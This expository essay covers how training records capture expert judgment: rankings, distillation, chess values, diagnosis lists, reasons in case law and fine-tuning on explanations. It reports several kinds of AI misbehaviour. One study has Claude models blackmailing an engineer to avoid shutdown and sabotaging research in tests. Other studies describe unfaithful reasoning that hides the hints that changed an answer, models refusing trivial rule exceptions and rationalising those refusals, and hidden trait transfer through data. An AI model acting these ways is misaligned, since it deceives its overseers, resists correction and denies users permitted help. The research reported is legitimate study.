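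A ranking of four answers settles six pairwise comparisons but carries fewer than six bits of information, because some of the comparisons follow from others. If P prefers C to A and A to B, then P also prefers C to B. Ouyang and colleagues had this problem when they built InstructGPT, for which labelers ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. When the researchers shuffled all the resulting pairs together as if they were independent evidence, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned accidents of its training data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking in a single training step.

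### A ranking as a series of choices

The standard way to train on a ranking is to treat it as several choices in a row. P picks the best manuscript from the whole stack, then the best of those that remain, and so on. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, describe as sampling without replacement. Each manuscript has a strength w = e^s, where s is its score, and the chance of picking it at any stage is its share of the remaining strength. The probability of ranking the four manuscripts in the order C, A, B, D is therefore:

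w(C) / [w(C) + w(A) + w(B) + w(D)] × w(A) / [w(A) + w(B) + w(D)] × w(B) / [w(B) + w(D)]

With P's totals as scores (7.7, 7.5, 5.9 and 3.7), this comes to 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.90, or 37%. With Q's totals (7.3, 5.5, 7.1 and 3.3), it comes to 0.50 × 0.16 × 0.98, or 8%. The first factor is the same for both editors, so knowing only that C came first wouldn't help anyone tell whether P or Q made the choice. P is between four and five times as likely as Q to produce the full ranking, and almost all of that difference comes from which manuscript took second place.

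The model makes some strong assumptions. One is that how much P prefers one manuscript to another doesn't depend on what else is in the stack. If someone adds a near copy of C, the formula lowers P's chance of picking A first from 41% to 27%, although most editors would see the two copies as one option and be as likely to pick A as before. The model also assumes that P works from the top down. An editor who starts by rejecting the worst paper would produce different rankings from the same scores. Nor does the model account for people often taking less care over the bottom of a list than over the top.

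With only two manuscripts, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, so a preference pair is the shortest possible ranking. The pair omits how much better the preferred answer was, why the expert preferred it, and how any other candidate would have compared. Preference files often label the two answers "chosen" and "rejected", but "rejected" is misleading. The developer usually has a model write both candidates, so the losing one may be something P would never have thought of, and the answers P would have considered may not appear. P may also think both candidates are bad.

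### Learning from a teacher's wrong answers

A neural network can give a probability to every possible answer, which no human expert does. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small "student" network to match all the probabilities of a larger "teacher", including those for the wrong answers. They called this method distillation. In their example, a photograph of a BMW, a hard label, which gives only the correct answer, would treat "garbage truck" and "carrot" as equally wrong, but a good teacher gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times higher than the one for "carrot".

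Such tiny probabilities have almost no effect on the training loss, so Hinton and his co-authors first make them larger. They divide the teacher's raw scores by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

q(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the raw score for answer i, and the sum covers all the answers. Suppose the teacher is nearly certain that an image shows a 2, and gives a 3 one chance in a million and a 7 one chance in a billion. At a temperature of 20, the 3 gets half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 about a third as much as the 2. The order is the same, but the probabilities of the 3 and the 7 are now large enough for the student to learn from.

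In a test on handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. This comparison may overstate the benefit of matching, because the researchers gave the network that made 146 errors no protection against overfitting, and some other protection might also have reduced its errors.

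In a second experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. The student then made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors happened because its scores for "3" were consistently too low. After the researchers raised those scores by a fixed amount, chosen to give the best test results, the student misread only 14 of the threes. It must have learned what a 3 looks like from how much probability the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

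### Values for every chess move

Chess offers a more direct test of how much a record loses by keeping only the expert's choice. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 as the expert. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, about 29 per position. They trained networks to play without searching through future moves. The largest, trained on these estimates for all the moves, reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but only 2299 in a tournament between engines.

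To compare different kinds of record, the researchers trained smaller networks, with 9 million parameters, in three ways. The first learned Stockfish's value for every legal move. The second learned a single value for each position and chose the move that led to the worst position for its opponent. The third learned only which move Stockfish rated best, which is how supervised fine-tuning on expert answers works. The researchers had the networks play one another and measured their strength in Elo points, with the best-move network set to zero in each comparison.

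| What the network learned | Elo with the same games | Elo with the same number of data points |
|---|---|---|
| Value of every legal move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 0 | 0 |

When the networks trained on the same games, and so on nearly the same positions, the one that learned the values of all the moves was far stronger than the others. A lead of 492 points corresponds to scoring about 94% against the weaker player, counting a draw as half a win. But the network trained on move values had about 29 times as many numbers to learn from. When each network got 40 million data points, it was no longer ahead of the network trained on position values. The best-move network was still about 250 points behind both, so they would score about 81% against it.

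Which comparison is more relevant depends on how much work it takes to produce the extra numbers. Stockfish had to evaluate every legal move to find the best one, so the best-move file left out evaluations the engine had already made. If P has already thought about revisions and another journal before rejecting a paper, writing down those thoughts takes little extra work, and the comparison with equal positions is more relevant. If P would have to evaluate each option from scratch, the comparison with equal data points is fairer. In that comparison, a developer would do just as well to ask for one value on each of many more cases.

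The experiment doesn't show that including the rejected moves made the difference. Position values contain no record of which moves Stockfish rejected, yet a network trained on them easily beat one trained on best moves. A network that has learned position values can evaluate the alternatives itself, because the rules of chess determine exactly which position follows from each move. In medicine or editing, no rules determine exactly what would have followed from a different decision. The value-trained networks also used more computation when playing, since they ran once for each legal move, while the best-move network ran only once per position.

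Trained on the same games, the best-move and position-value networks chose Stockfish's top move almost equally often, 56.7% and 58.5% of the time. But the position-value network's ranking of all the legal moves, including those it didn't play, was closer to Stockfish's. The correlation was 0.215, against 0.116 for the best-move network. (Training on every move gave 0.259.) The position-value network also solved 77.5% of chess puzzles, while the best-move network solved 65.7%. A developer who checked only how often the model agreed with the expert would have missed most of this difference.

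Ruoss and colleagues suspect that best-move training does badly because it discards everything else in the values, and that training on probabilities for all the moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) offers some indirect support. It starts from what it describes as the strongest chess network of this kind, which learned to predict how often a search program visited each move and picks its own move in a single step. However, the network's design is also adapted to chess, so its strength can't be attributed to the training records alone.

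Visit counts distinguish an alternative that a search program rejected from one it never examined, which neither a best move nor a list of values can do. For example, the program might make 600 visits to the move it plays, 300 to one it rejects and none to a third.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

Doctors already write down some of their alternatives in a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, in order of plausibility. The lower entries can matter as much as the first. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* that a doctor who lists melanoma second may still order a biopsy. Similarly, a steroid cream is a reasonable first treatment for a rash that could be eczema or psoriasis, but if the alternative to eczema is a fungal infection, the cream might make the infection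 worse.

Liu and colleagues trained a model on dermatologists' ranked lists of diagnoses. Between 1 and 29 dermatologists reviewed each of about 14,000 cases and gave up to three diagnoses, which together covered 421 conditions. One diagnosis out of 421 could carry at most 8.7 bits of information, and three in order could carry at most 26.1. The real figures are much lower because most conditions are implausible for any given photograph. The researchers weighted each diagnosis by its place on the dermatologist's list, added up the weights for each case, and used each diagnosis's share of the total as a soft label.

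A simple version of this rule gives one vote to the first diagnosis, half a vote to the second and a third of a vote to the third. Suppose one dermatologist writes "eczema, psoriasis, fungal infection", another writes "psoriasis, eczema" and a third writes only "eczema". Eczema then gets 58% of the votes, psoriasis 35% and the fungal infection 8%. A majority vote on first diagnoses would have recorded only eczema.

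These shares don't measure anyone's confidence. A dermatologist who is 95% sure of eczema and one who is 51% sure both give psoriasis half a vote if they write it second. The list shows only the order of the diagnoses, and the gaps between their shares come from the rule.

On 963 cases, the model's first diagnosis matched the top diagnosis of a separate panel of three dermatologists 67% of the time, and one of its first three matched it 90% of the time. Another group of dermatologists scored 63% and 75%. The top-three comparison favors the model, because the dermatologists often gave fewer than three diagnoses when they felt sure, while the model always had three chances. These scores also don't measure how much the model gained from the lower-ranked diagnoses, since it learned from the whole lists.

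The lists also record ties. Clinicians could give two diagnoses the same rank, and when Liu and colleagues needed a single first diagnosis, they had to break ties at random for 13% of the dermatologists' answers and 24% of the primary care doctors'. In these cases the clinicians had recorded that another diagnosis was just as good, but with only one label per answer, it would have counted as wrong.

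A missing diagnosis is harder to interpret, because the dermatologist may have ruled it out or may not have thought of it. In fact, Liu and colleagues hope their model will remind clinicians of conditions they hadn't considered. The list contains the diagnoses the doctor still considers possible, so it leaves out the ones the doctor rejected most firmly. A dermatologist who looked carefully for signs of melanoma and found none writes the same list as one who never looked. To record the difference, the developer would have to ask separately what the doctor had excluded.

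Developers often reduce even these lists to one label when they test a model. In an example from Stutz and colleagues, one dermatologist listed pyogenic granuloma (a low-risk growth), then hemangioma, then melanoma. If the test keeps only the first condition, a model gets full marks for answering "pyogenic granuloma" and none for warning of melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues instead use the lists to estimate many plausible sets of probabilities for each case, then average the model's score over those sets. A setting controls how far to trust the dermatologists. One of their two methods adapts the Plackett–Luce model to incomplete lists with ties. They found substantial uncertainty about the right label in most of the cases, and concluded that ordinary testing can overstate a model's performance by several percentage points.

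The same problem affects models that give a set of possible answers. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) studied a method that sizes the sets so that they contain the right label a chosen share of the time. When the method used majority-vote labels and aimed for 72%, the sets' coverage of the experts' own annotations fell short by 10% on average. Drawing several labels for each case from the experts' combined opinions closed the gap.

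Sometimes experts write the lists and a later step loses them. To compare models with individual dermatologists, *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) had to reconstruct which dermatologist had written what from the public release of the SCIN dataset. This worked for 78 of 318 cases. Those 78 had longer lists and less confident dermatologists than the other 240, so they weren't a representative sample.

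### One right answer among many

Many tasks have a huge number of right answers, and the expert has time to write only one. Mathematicians can phrase the same proof in millions of ways. A developer who wants good proofs doesn't need to know why the expert chose one wording over another, but the training loss still rewards the model for predicting the expert's wording.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study what a learner can achieve in this situation. In the simplest version, each question has a set of right answers, and the expert always gives one of them. The learner succeeds if it answers new questions correctly about as often as the expert does, even if it chooses different answers.

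The usual method is to pick the model that gives the expert's answers the highest probability. This works well if the learner knows in advance a small set of possibilities for how the expert chooses answers. It can fail badly if the learner knows only that the standard of correctness belongs to a small set.

For example, suppose there are two theories about which replies to a question are right. The true theory allows 11 replies, the false one allows 10, and the only reply they share is the one the expert always gives. A learner that assumes experts choose evenly among right answers gives this reply a probability of 1 in 11 under the true theory and 1 in 10 under the false one. The false theory therefore fits the demonstrations better, so the learner selects it, and more demonstrations strengthen the apparent evidence for it. If the learner then chooses evenly from the false list, it is right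 10% of the time, while the expert is always right. Joshi and colleagues prove that in cases like this the learner's accuracy can be as close to zero as we like.

A language model would probably avoid that mistake, because it doesn't have to assume that experts choose evenly and could just copy the reply it keeps seeing. But Joshi and colleagues also prove that a learner with this freedom can match the expert perfectly on the questions in the file and still do almost anything on new ones. Suppose that under one theory only "0" is ever right, and under another "0" and "1" are both always right. An expert who writes "0" every time fits both theories. The likelihood doesn't rule out answering "1" to a new question, so the learner's answer depends on its prior leanings.

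The paper offers a better method for the case where the expert is always right. The learner keeps a list of candidate standards, each with a weight (a number of votes, unrelated to P's attribute weights) that starts at 1, and repeats these steps:

1. It gives the answer that has the most total weight behind it.
2. It sees the expert's answer, but nobody says whether its own was right.
3. It removes every standard that would call the expert's answer wrong.
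4. It doubles the weight of every remaining standard that would call its own answer wrong.

The method depends on the fourth step. An answer that the expert didn't show might be perfectly good, so the learner can't treat it as rejected. But the learner gives more weight to the standards that the answer fails to meet, in case those standards are right.

The total weight never rises. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the standards it removes for accepting only its own answer weigh at least as much as those it doubles for accepting only the expert's. The weight of the true standard doubles every time the learner makes a mistake, so after M mistakes it is 2^M, and this can't exceed the starting total. With N candidate standards:

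2^M ≤ N, so M ≤ log₂ N

With 1,024 candidate standards, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, however many questions it gets. If it skipped the doubling and took a simple majority vote among the standards that fit the evidence so far, it could make more than 500.

This result shows that a learner can, in principle, match an expert's accuracy without learning which answers the expert rejected, or even how the expert chooses among good ones. It doesn't give developers a practical way to train language models, because nobody could keep a separate weight for every standard that a large network might represent.

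That is enough for someone who wants correct proofs, but it is less helpful for someone who wants to copy P, because P's choices among acceptable answers may be what makes P valuable to the journal. If P could accept either of two competent papers and always takes the more unusual one, a model that picked at random would be equally correct, but the journal would publish a different mix of papers.

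### Traits that nobody can see in the answers

Although answers leave out so much, they can sometimes transmit things that don't seem to be in them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to leave only numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Other models given the same numbers couldn't detect the preference.

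The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different starting models. The paper gives a mathematical reason. Suppose the teacher's parameters equal the shared starting parameters plus a small change, Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its parameters move by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is:

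Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves towards it. This holds for any input, even one that has nothing to do with owls. In a related experiment with handwritten digits, a student learned to recognise more than half of them by matching only the teacher's extra outputs, which didn't stand for any digit, on random noise.

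The argument works only if the teacher and student start from the same parameters, or nearly the same. A human expert like P has no Δ, because P's brain didn't begin as a copy of the language model. Training the model to match P's verdicts therefore has no general tendency to move its parameters towards P's taste, and the model can't learn through this kind of hidden channel which alternatives P considered and dropped.

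But a developer can open the channel by accident. Because P's time is expensive, a journal might fine-tune a model on 500 of P's verdicts, have that model label 50,000 more manuscripts, and train a fresh copy of the same starting model on the labeled manuscripts. The copy could acquire traits of the first model that nobody can find in the labels, including traits P never had.

Traits can also pass between unrelated models through style. Some open models, after fine-tuning on everyday answers written by Claude, call themselves Claude more often, even when the answers never mention the name. They have probably seen enough of Claude's writing in pretraining to recognise it. A human expert's written replies could have a similar effect. If P's rejection letters are short and dry, a model might associate them with editors who write that way and pick up those editors' preferences. Those preferences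 would come from what other people have written about such editors, and P might not share them.

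## Reasons: what explanations add to answers

Experts often give reasons with their answers. Editor P's rejection letter might say that the sample was too small, and a judge's decision may come with fifty pages of explanation. A developer who includes these reasons in the training file gives the model a statement of which considerations decided the case, which a verdict alone lacks. If that statement is true, it can narrow down the expert's judgment a good deal.

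### Outcomes and reasons in case law

Common-law courts follow precedent, which means they decide a case the way an earlier court decided the same kind of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists the question of when two cases count as "the same" among the main philosophical problems. Suppose a court orders a café to compensate a customer who slipped on a wet floor. The outcome fits a rule about wet floors, a rule about cafés and a rule about any danger a business could easily have removed. If a customer later trips over a loose carpet in a bank, the court hearing that case needs to know which rule the first court applied.

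*Do precedents create rules?* (2005) argues that a court that sets a precedent decides only how the reasons balance in the case before it, without making a rule, and that later courts have to assume it decided correctly. Later courts can still "distinguish" the precedent, or decline to follow it because the new case differs in some relevant way. This is hard to explain if precedents work like statutes.

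Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, describes the doctrine of precedent as a kind of logic that constrains later courts but leaves them some freedom in new circumstances. His two models of it both treat a case as a list of factors, each of which favours one side. The first model uses only the outcomes of earlier cases. Under this model, according to *When Precedents Clash* (2024), an earlier decision applies to a later case if the later case has every factor that favoured the winning side and no new factor against that side, so that side's position is at least as strong as before.

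The second model also uses the court's reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) records each precedent as the factors in the case, the outcome, and a reason, which is a set of factors that all favour that outcome. By giving the reason, the court ranks those factors above all the factors in the case that favour the opposite outcome.

Suppose P accepts manuscript H, which reports a new finding and has public data, but has a small sample and a result nobody has replicated. If a manuscript can have or lack each of these four factors, there are 16 possible combinations.

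| What P records | What P has ranked | Combinations settled |
|---|---|---|
| "Accept" | New finding and public data together outrank small sample and no replication | 4 of 16 |
| "Accept, because the finding is new" | New finding alone outranks small sample and no replication | 8 of 16 |

Now suppose P receives manuscript J, which has a new finding and a small sample but no public data. P might have accepted H only because its data were public, so the acceptance alone doesn't settle what to do with J. P's reason does settle it, because P has already ranked a new finding above a small sample, and rejecting J for its small sample would reverse that ranking.

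The reason also reveals more about P's attribute weights than the verdict does. If P adds up weights, accepting H shows that the two advantages together outweigh the two drawbacks, and the stated reason shows that the new finding alone outweighs them. If every way of dividing a total weight of 1 among the four factors is equally likely at the start, the acceptance rules out half of the possibilities and the reason rules out three quarters. A reason that names everything in the manuscript's favour, such as "Because the finding is new and the data are public", adds no information beyond the verdict. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* likewise treats the outcome-only model as the special case in which the reason is always everything that favoured the winner.

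P keeps some freedom even after giving a reason. If manuscript K has a new finding but its author has hidden a conflict of interest, P can accept or reject it, because the ranking from H doesn't include conflicts of interest. Rejecting K for that reason would add an entry. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* argues that courts together build a shared ranking of reasons in the same way, case by case, instead of writing and amending rules.

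A journal could in principle extract such a ranking from P's letters, but real factors come in degrees. P may think that a new finding outweighs the small size of a sample of 40 and still reject a paper with a new finding and a sample of 6. The journal can't tell from "because the finding is new" how small a sample P would accept.

### When to break a rule

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, studied cases where the degree matters. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a rule and six versions of an exception to it. In one, a friend baking a birthday cake asks you to buy flour for no more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs from $10.01 to $25, depending on the version. Each of the 303 participants, all in the United States, saw one version of every scenario, answered yes or no, and then explained their answer.

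People made exceptions when the violation was small or the rule seemed unfair. When the flour cost $10.01, one cent over the limit, 92.3% of them bought it. 72.7% accepted the return of a shirt that had arrived torn, although company policy required shirts to be in their original condition. Language models mostly refused to make exceptions, even over one cent.

The researchers then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, training a separate model for each scenario. Some models learned from people's yes-or-no answers alone, and others from the answers followed by the explanations, which brought the average response to about 18 words. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the models' refusal rates and people's.

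| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 43 | 37 |
| Trained on answers | 29 | 16 |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 16 | 22 |
| Trained with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 24 | 16 |

The GPT-4o column looks like strong evidence for explanations, especially since each of those models learned from only 50 explained answers, compared with 303 bare ones. The two averages cover slightly different scenarios because OpenAI rejected many of the training files under its usage policies. It accepted four scenarios in both forms and the flour scenario only with explanations. This difference can't account for the result, because even if the model trained on explanations had matched people perfectly on flour, its average gap on the other four scenarios would have been about 20 points, still well below 29.

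The Gemini results are harder to reconcile with the paper's claim that explanations were "critical". Google accepted all the files, so the researchers could train on 303 responses for each of the ten scenarios, with and without explanations. In this cleaner comparison, training on the answers alone gave better results.

I think the most likely reading is that explanations helped GPT-4o learn faster.

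The researchers tested each model on the same six versions of the scenario it had trained on, so the yes-or-no answers already contained the refusal rates the model was supposed to match. Training pushes a model towards those rates, so one that had fully learned its 303 answers would have had a gap close to zero. GPT-4o's 29-point gap therefore suggests that it hadn't finished learning from the answers, and isn't evidence that the answers lacked the information.

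The explanations came after the answers, so a model couldn't use its explanation to work out what to answer. The loss for each response has two parts:

loss = −log p(answer | case) − log p(explanation | case, answer)

The second part can change the answer only because the same parameters produce both. To predict that somebody will write "It's only a penny more", a model has to register how far the price is above the limit, and parameters that register this can also make the model more willing to buy the flour. (Putting the reasoning first isn't a guaranteed improvement. In an experiment on predicting journal tiers, reasoning trained by reinforcement did worse than direct training on the answers.)

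Explanations also give a model more text to learn from. Fifty responses of 18 words come to about 900 words, three times as many as 303 responses of one word. Some of GPT-4o's improvement might come from the extra text rather than the reasons in it. A developer could test this by shuffling the explanations among people who gave the same answer to different versions of a scenario, so that someone's refusal to pay $10.01 is paired with a complaint about $25. If training on the shuffled explanations worked as well as training on the originals, the reasons weren't what helped.

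The gaps measured before fine-tuning are probably too large, because the researchers ran the original models at a temperature of zero where they could, and the fine-tuned ones at the default setting. About 27% of people refused to take back the torn shirt. A model that gives refusal a probability of 60% is 33 points away from them if it refuses 60% of the time, but 73 points away at a temperature of zero, where it always refuses. When the researchers also ran the fine-tuned models at zero, those trained on bare answers refused 54% of the time (GPT-4o) and 62% (Gemini), much less often than the original models. So fine-tuning made the models more flexible, but the table can't show exactly how much. The comparison between answers and explanations doesn't have this problem, because both kinds of fine-tuned model used the default setting.

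The last row of the table is the best evidence that the models learned something general. A model trained on explanations about flour, for example, also moved closer to people on late essays and airline tickets. The models had learned to refuse serious violations more often than trivial ones, rather than just becoming more lenient about everything, because they matched people less well when the researchers shuffled the severity levels. Oddly, Gemini's gap was smaller on other scenarios than on its own, possibly because errors in opposite directions cancel when researchers average the refusal rates of several models.

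The participants needed no expertise, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues point out that professionals might stick more closely to policy. Experts' reasons could also contain facts the model never learned. "One cent is not going to break the bank" points the model to something it has already learned, but if P writes that an assay can't tell two proteins apart, that may be new to it. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can use reasons that contain new facts.

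### Teaching Claude to explain itself

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests. In these tests, a model has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

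The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples with instructions such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The new examples showed the same behaviour but contained more discussion of ethics. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much text of the same kind reduced it to about 1%.

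The first set of examples also contained reasons, so this is not simply a comparison of answers without reasons and answers with them. In one example from that set, the model refuses to sabotage a competing system because doing so would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks, but it spends most of its response on other things. The temporary instructions also changed more than the amount of reasoning, since they told the model to favour transparency and to leave final decisions to people. The researchers got similar results after cutting every set to 8,000 examples, so the number of examples made little difference.

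In their most interesting dataset, a user has an ethical problem and Claude gives advice. None of the examples show the model itself resisting temptation. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, because the people who run the grid should make that decision, and explains why an earlier accident matters more than the architect may think. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations produced the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of safety tests.

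This looks a lot like the difference between Horty's two models. Claude does nothing in the advice examples that resembles refusing to blackmail an engineer, so the model couldn't just have copied the action. But a reason such as "the people responsible should make this decision" applies in both situations. The model may instead have picked up a generally careful, law-abiding character from the advice, without learning any particular reason.

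Kutasov and colleagues then removed steps from the process that produced the advice. In the full process, Claude drafted a user's question and revised it, then wrote a response and revised that to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. The misbehaviour rate was 2% when Claude skipped revising the questions, within the margin of error of the full process, but 19% when it skipped revising the responses, hardly better than with no training.

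The unrevised responses were still advice, and Claude had written them under an instruction to follow the constitution. So training on explanations of some kind isn't enough. Either the revised responses gave better reasons, or the revision improved something else that mattered, and the experiment can't separate these possibilities. The researchers conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two seems to work best. They also had some success with documents that explain the constitution.

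The main limitation for someone who wants to copy an expert is that no expert was involved. Claude wrote the behaviour and the reasons and revised them together until they fitted a published document, whereas P's reasons come from a person who may not know why a paper seemed weak. Anthropic also ran the tests on its own models, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out bad behaviour in situations they didn't test. A low rate of blackmail is good for safety, but a model could achieve it without weighing each consideration as its written reasons suggest.

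### Are stated reasons the real ones?

If P says that a paper was accepted for its originality when it was accepted because it came from a famous laboratory, the ranking we extract from P's reasons will be wrong. Psychologists have found that people give wrong reasons like this without lying.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their choices with general theories about why people choose things, such as the theory that shoppers choose stockings for the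 quality of the knit, and that an outsider with the same theories would give the same explanation.

If P's reasons are of this sort, they will add little to a training file. A pretrained language model has read many explanations of why editors reject papers and could have supplied "the sample was too small" without P's help. But the stockings were an extreme case, because they gave shoppers no good reason to prefer any pair. Manuscripts do differ, and when P rejects a paper because two of its figures are copies of each other, there is little reason to doubt that explanation. P's reasons are more likely to be doubtful in close decisions, where a small influence that P doesn't notice can decide the outcome. A developer would also learn the most about P's weights from those decisions.

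Asking for reasons can also change the answer. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings correlated at 0.55 with trained tasters' rankings when students simply tasted the jams, but at 0.11 when they first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Wilson and Schooler argue that the students who gave reasons focused on qualities that were easy to put into words, then adjusted their ratings to match. Experts have a better vocabulary for their own field, so the effect may be weaker for them.

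The developer therefore has to choose whether P gives the reason or the verdict first, and both orders have a drawback. If P writes the reason first, the verdict may drift towards whatever is easiest to describe. If P gives the verdict first, as the participants did in the exceptions experiment, the verdict avoids this drift, but P may write a reason to fit it.

Language models' explanations have similar problems. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the right answer to questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so about 39% of the time. Both models are old now, but in Freedman and Toni's more recent experiments on drugs and public policy, deleting the attribute that a model had named as most important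 often left its choice unchanged.

In the exceptions experiment, the researchers also asked GPT-4o whether to buy the flour at $10.01 and told it to use a particular ethical theory. It refused under all three theories they tried. When told to judge by consequences, it said the friend might be upset. When told to judge by duties, it said the friend had given an instruction, and when told to judge by virtues, it said buying the flour would be a small breach of integrity. Three theories can agree, but it is not very plausible that the friend would rather have no birthday cake than pay another cent. It seems much more likely that the model would have refused anyway and found a suitable argument each time.

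Fine-tuning on people's explanations doesn't necessarily fix this. After training, the models' explanations in the exceptions experiment were, on average, almost indistinguishable from people's on a measure of similarity in meaning. The models had therefore learned what people say about flour and torn shirts, but this doesn't show that those reasons produced their answers, because they always answered before explaining.

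### Training on inaccurate reasons

Suppose P favours papers from famous laboratories without realising it, and always gives originality as the reason. With unlimited letters and a flexible enough model, training would minimise each part of the two-part loss separately. The model would favour famous laboratories, because that best predicts P's verdicts, and it would write about originality, because that best predicts P's reasons. Learning the inaccurate reasons wouldn't make the model worse at predicting P's verdicts on manuscripts like those in the file, but its explanations would misdescribe how it reaches its own verdicts, as P's do.

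Because the two parts share parameters, they are more likely to interfere with each other when there are only a few hundred letters. Training on letters that keep mentioning originality could make the model's verdicts depend more on originality than P's do. The model might then reject an unoriginal paper from a famous laboratory that P would have accepted. This is an error if the journal wants to predict P's verdicts, but a journal that thinks P is wrong to favor famous laboratories might prefer the model's verdict.

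In that case, the reasons supply something the verdicts couldn't. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's aims from their errors. P's letters can help separate the two if they are a poor guide to what caused each verdict but a good guide to what P thinks should matter. This assumption is plausible for a conscientious editor, but it fails for one who writes whatever will upset the author least.

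Courts make a similar choice when they work from the reasons in an earlier judge's written opinion, even though the judge may have decided the case partly out of irritation with one of the lawyers. A journal could likewise treat P's letters as policy for its next editor. The reasons would then have to be consistent and defensible, but whether they actually caused P's verdicts would matter much less.

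Even a reason that made no difference to the verdict can show the model what P noticed. If P writes that the researchers tested the control group in a different season, the model gets an example of a detail that a careful reader picks out of forty pages. The verdict alone would not have pointed to that detail. These signs of what an expert noticed may be among the more useful things in the expert's letters.

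A developer can also check reasons before training on them, for example by using Horty's ranking to look for conflicts. If P accepts H because a new finding outranks a small sample, then rejects another paper with a new finding because its sample is small, the two reasons conflict. The second sample might have been much smaller, or something P didn't mention might have decided one of the cases. To test whether the unmentioned factor was the authors' laboratory, the journal could remove the authors' names from a random half of P's manuscripts. If papers from famous laboratories do worse without the names, P has been leaving a reason out of the decision letters.

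## New cases: which rule the model carries over

Suppose the journal fine-tunes a model on P's verdicts and letters, then starts to accept replication studies, which repeat earlier experiments to check their results. P has never judged one. A model that learned the rule "P likes new findings" will reject nearly all of them, because a replication is unoriginal almost by definition. But P may like new findings because they tell readers something they didn't know, and a model that learned "P likes papers that tell readers something they didn't know" could accept a careful replication that overturns a famous result. Both rules fit every verdict in the file, so how the model treats replications depends on the leanings it had before fine-tuning.

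Those leanings come mostly from pretraining, but a developer can try to change them by training the model on extra documents before it sees any of the expert's answers. This is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

### The cheese experiment

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this with conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone could have these preferences because the favoured cheeses are cheap and easy to find, because they are American, or because of taste alone.

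The researchers wrote two specifications that included the same cheese preferences, but one explained them by the value of affordable things and the other by a fondness for America. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, one copy per specification, on varied synthetic documents discussing that specification. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

The two models then gave different answers on subjects unrelated to cheese. The model given the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The model given the America documents agreed more often with pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

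Documents that praise America might make a model pro-American even without the cheese conversations. To check this, Li and colleagues trained other models on the documents and general instruction-following, but not on those conversations. These models showed the intended values less strongly than the models that were also trained on the conversations. So the cheese conversations seem to have strengthened whichever value the documents had linked to them.

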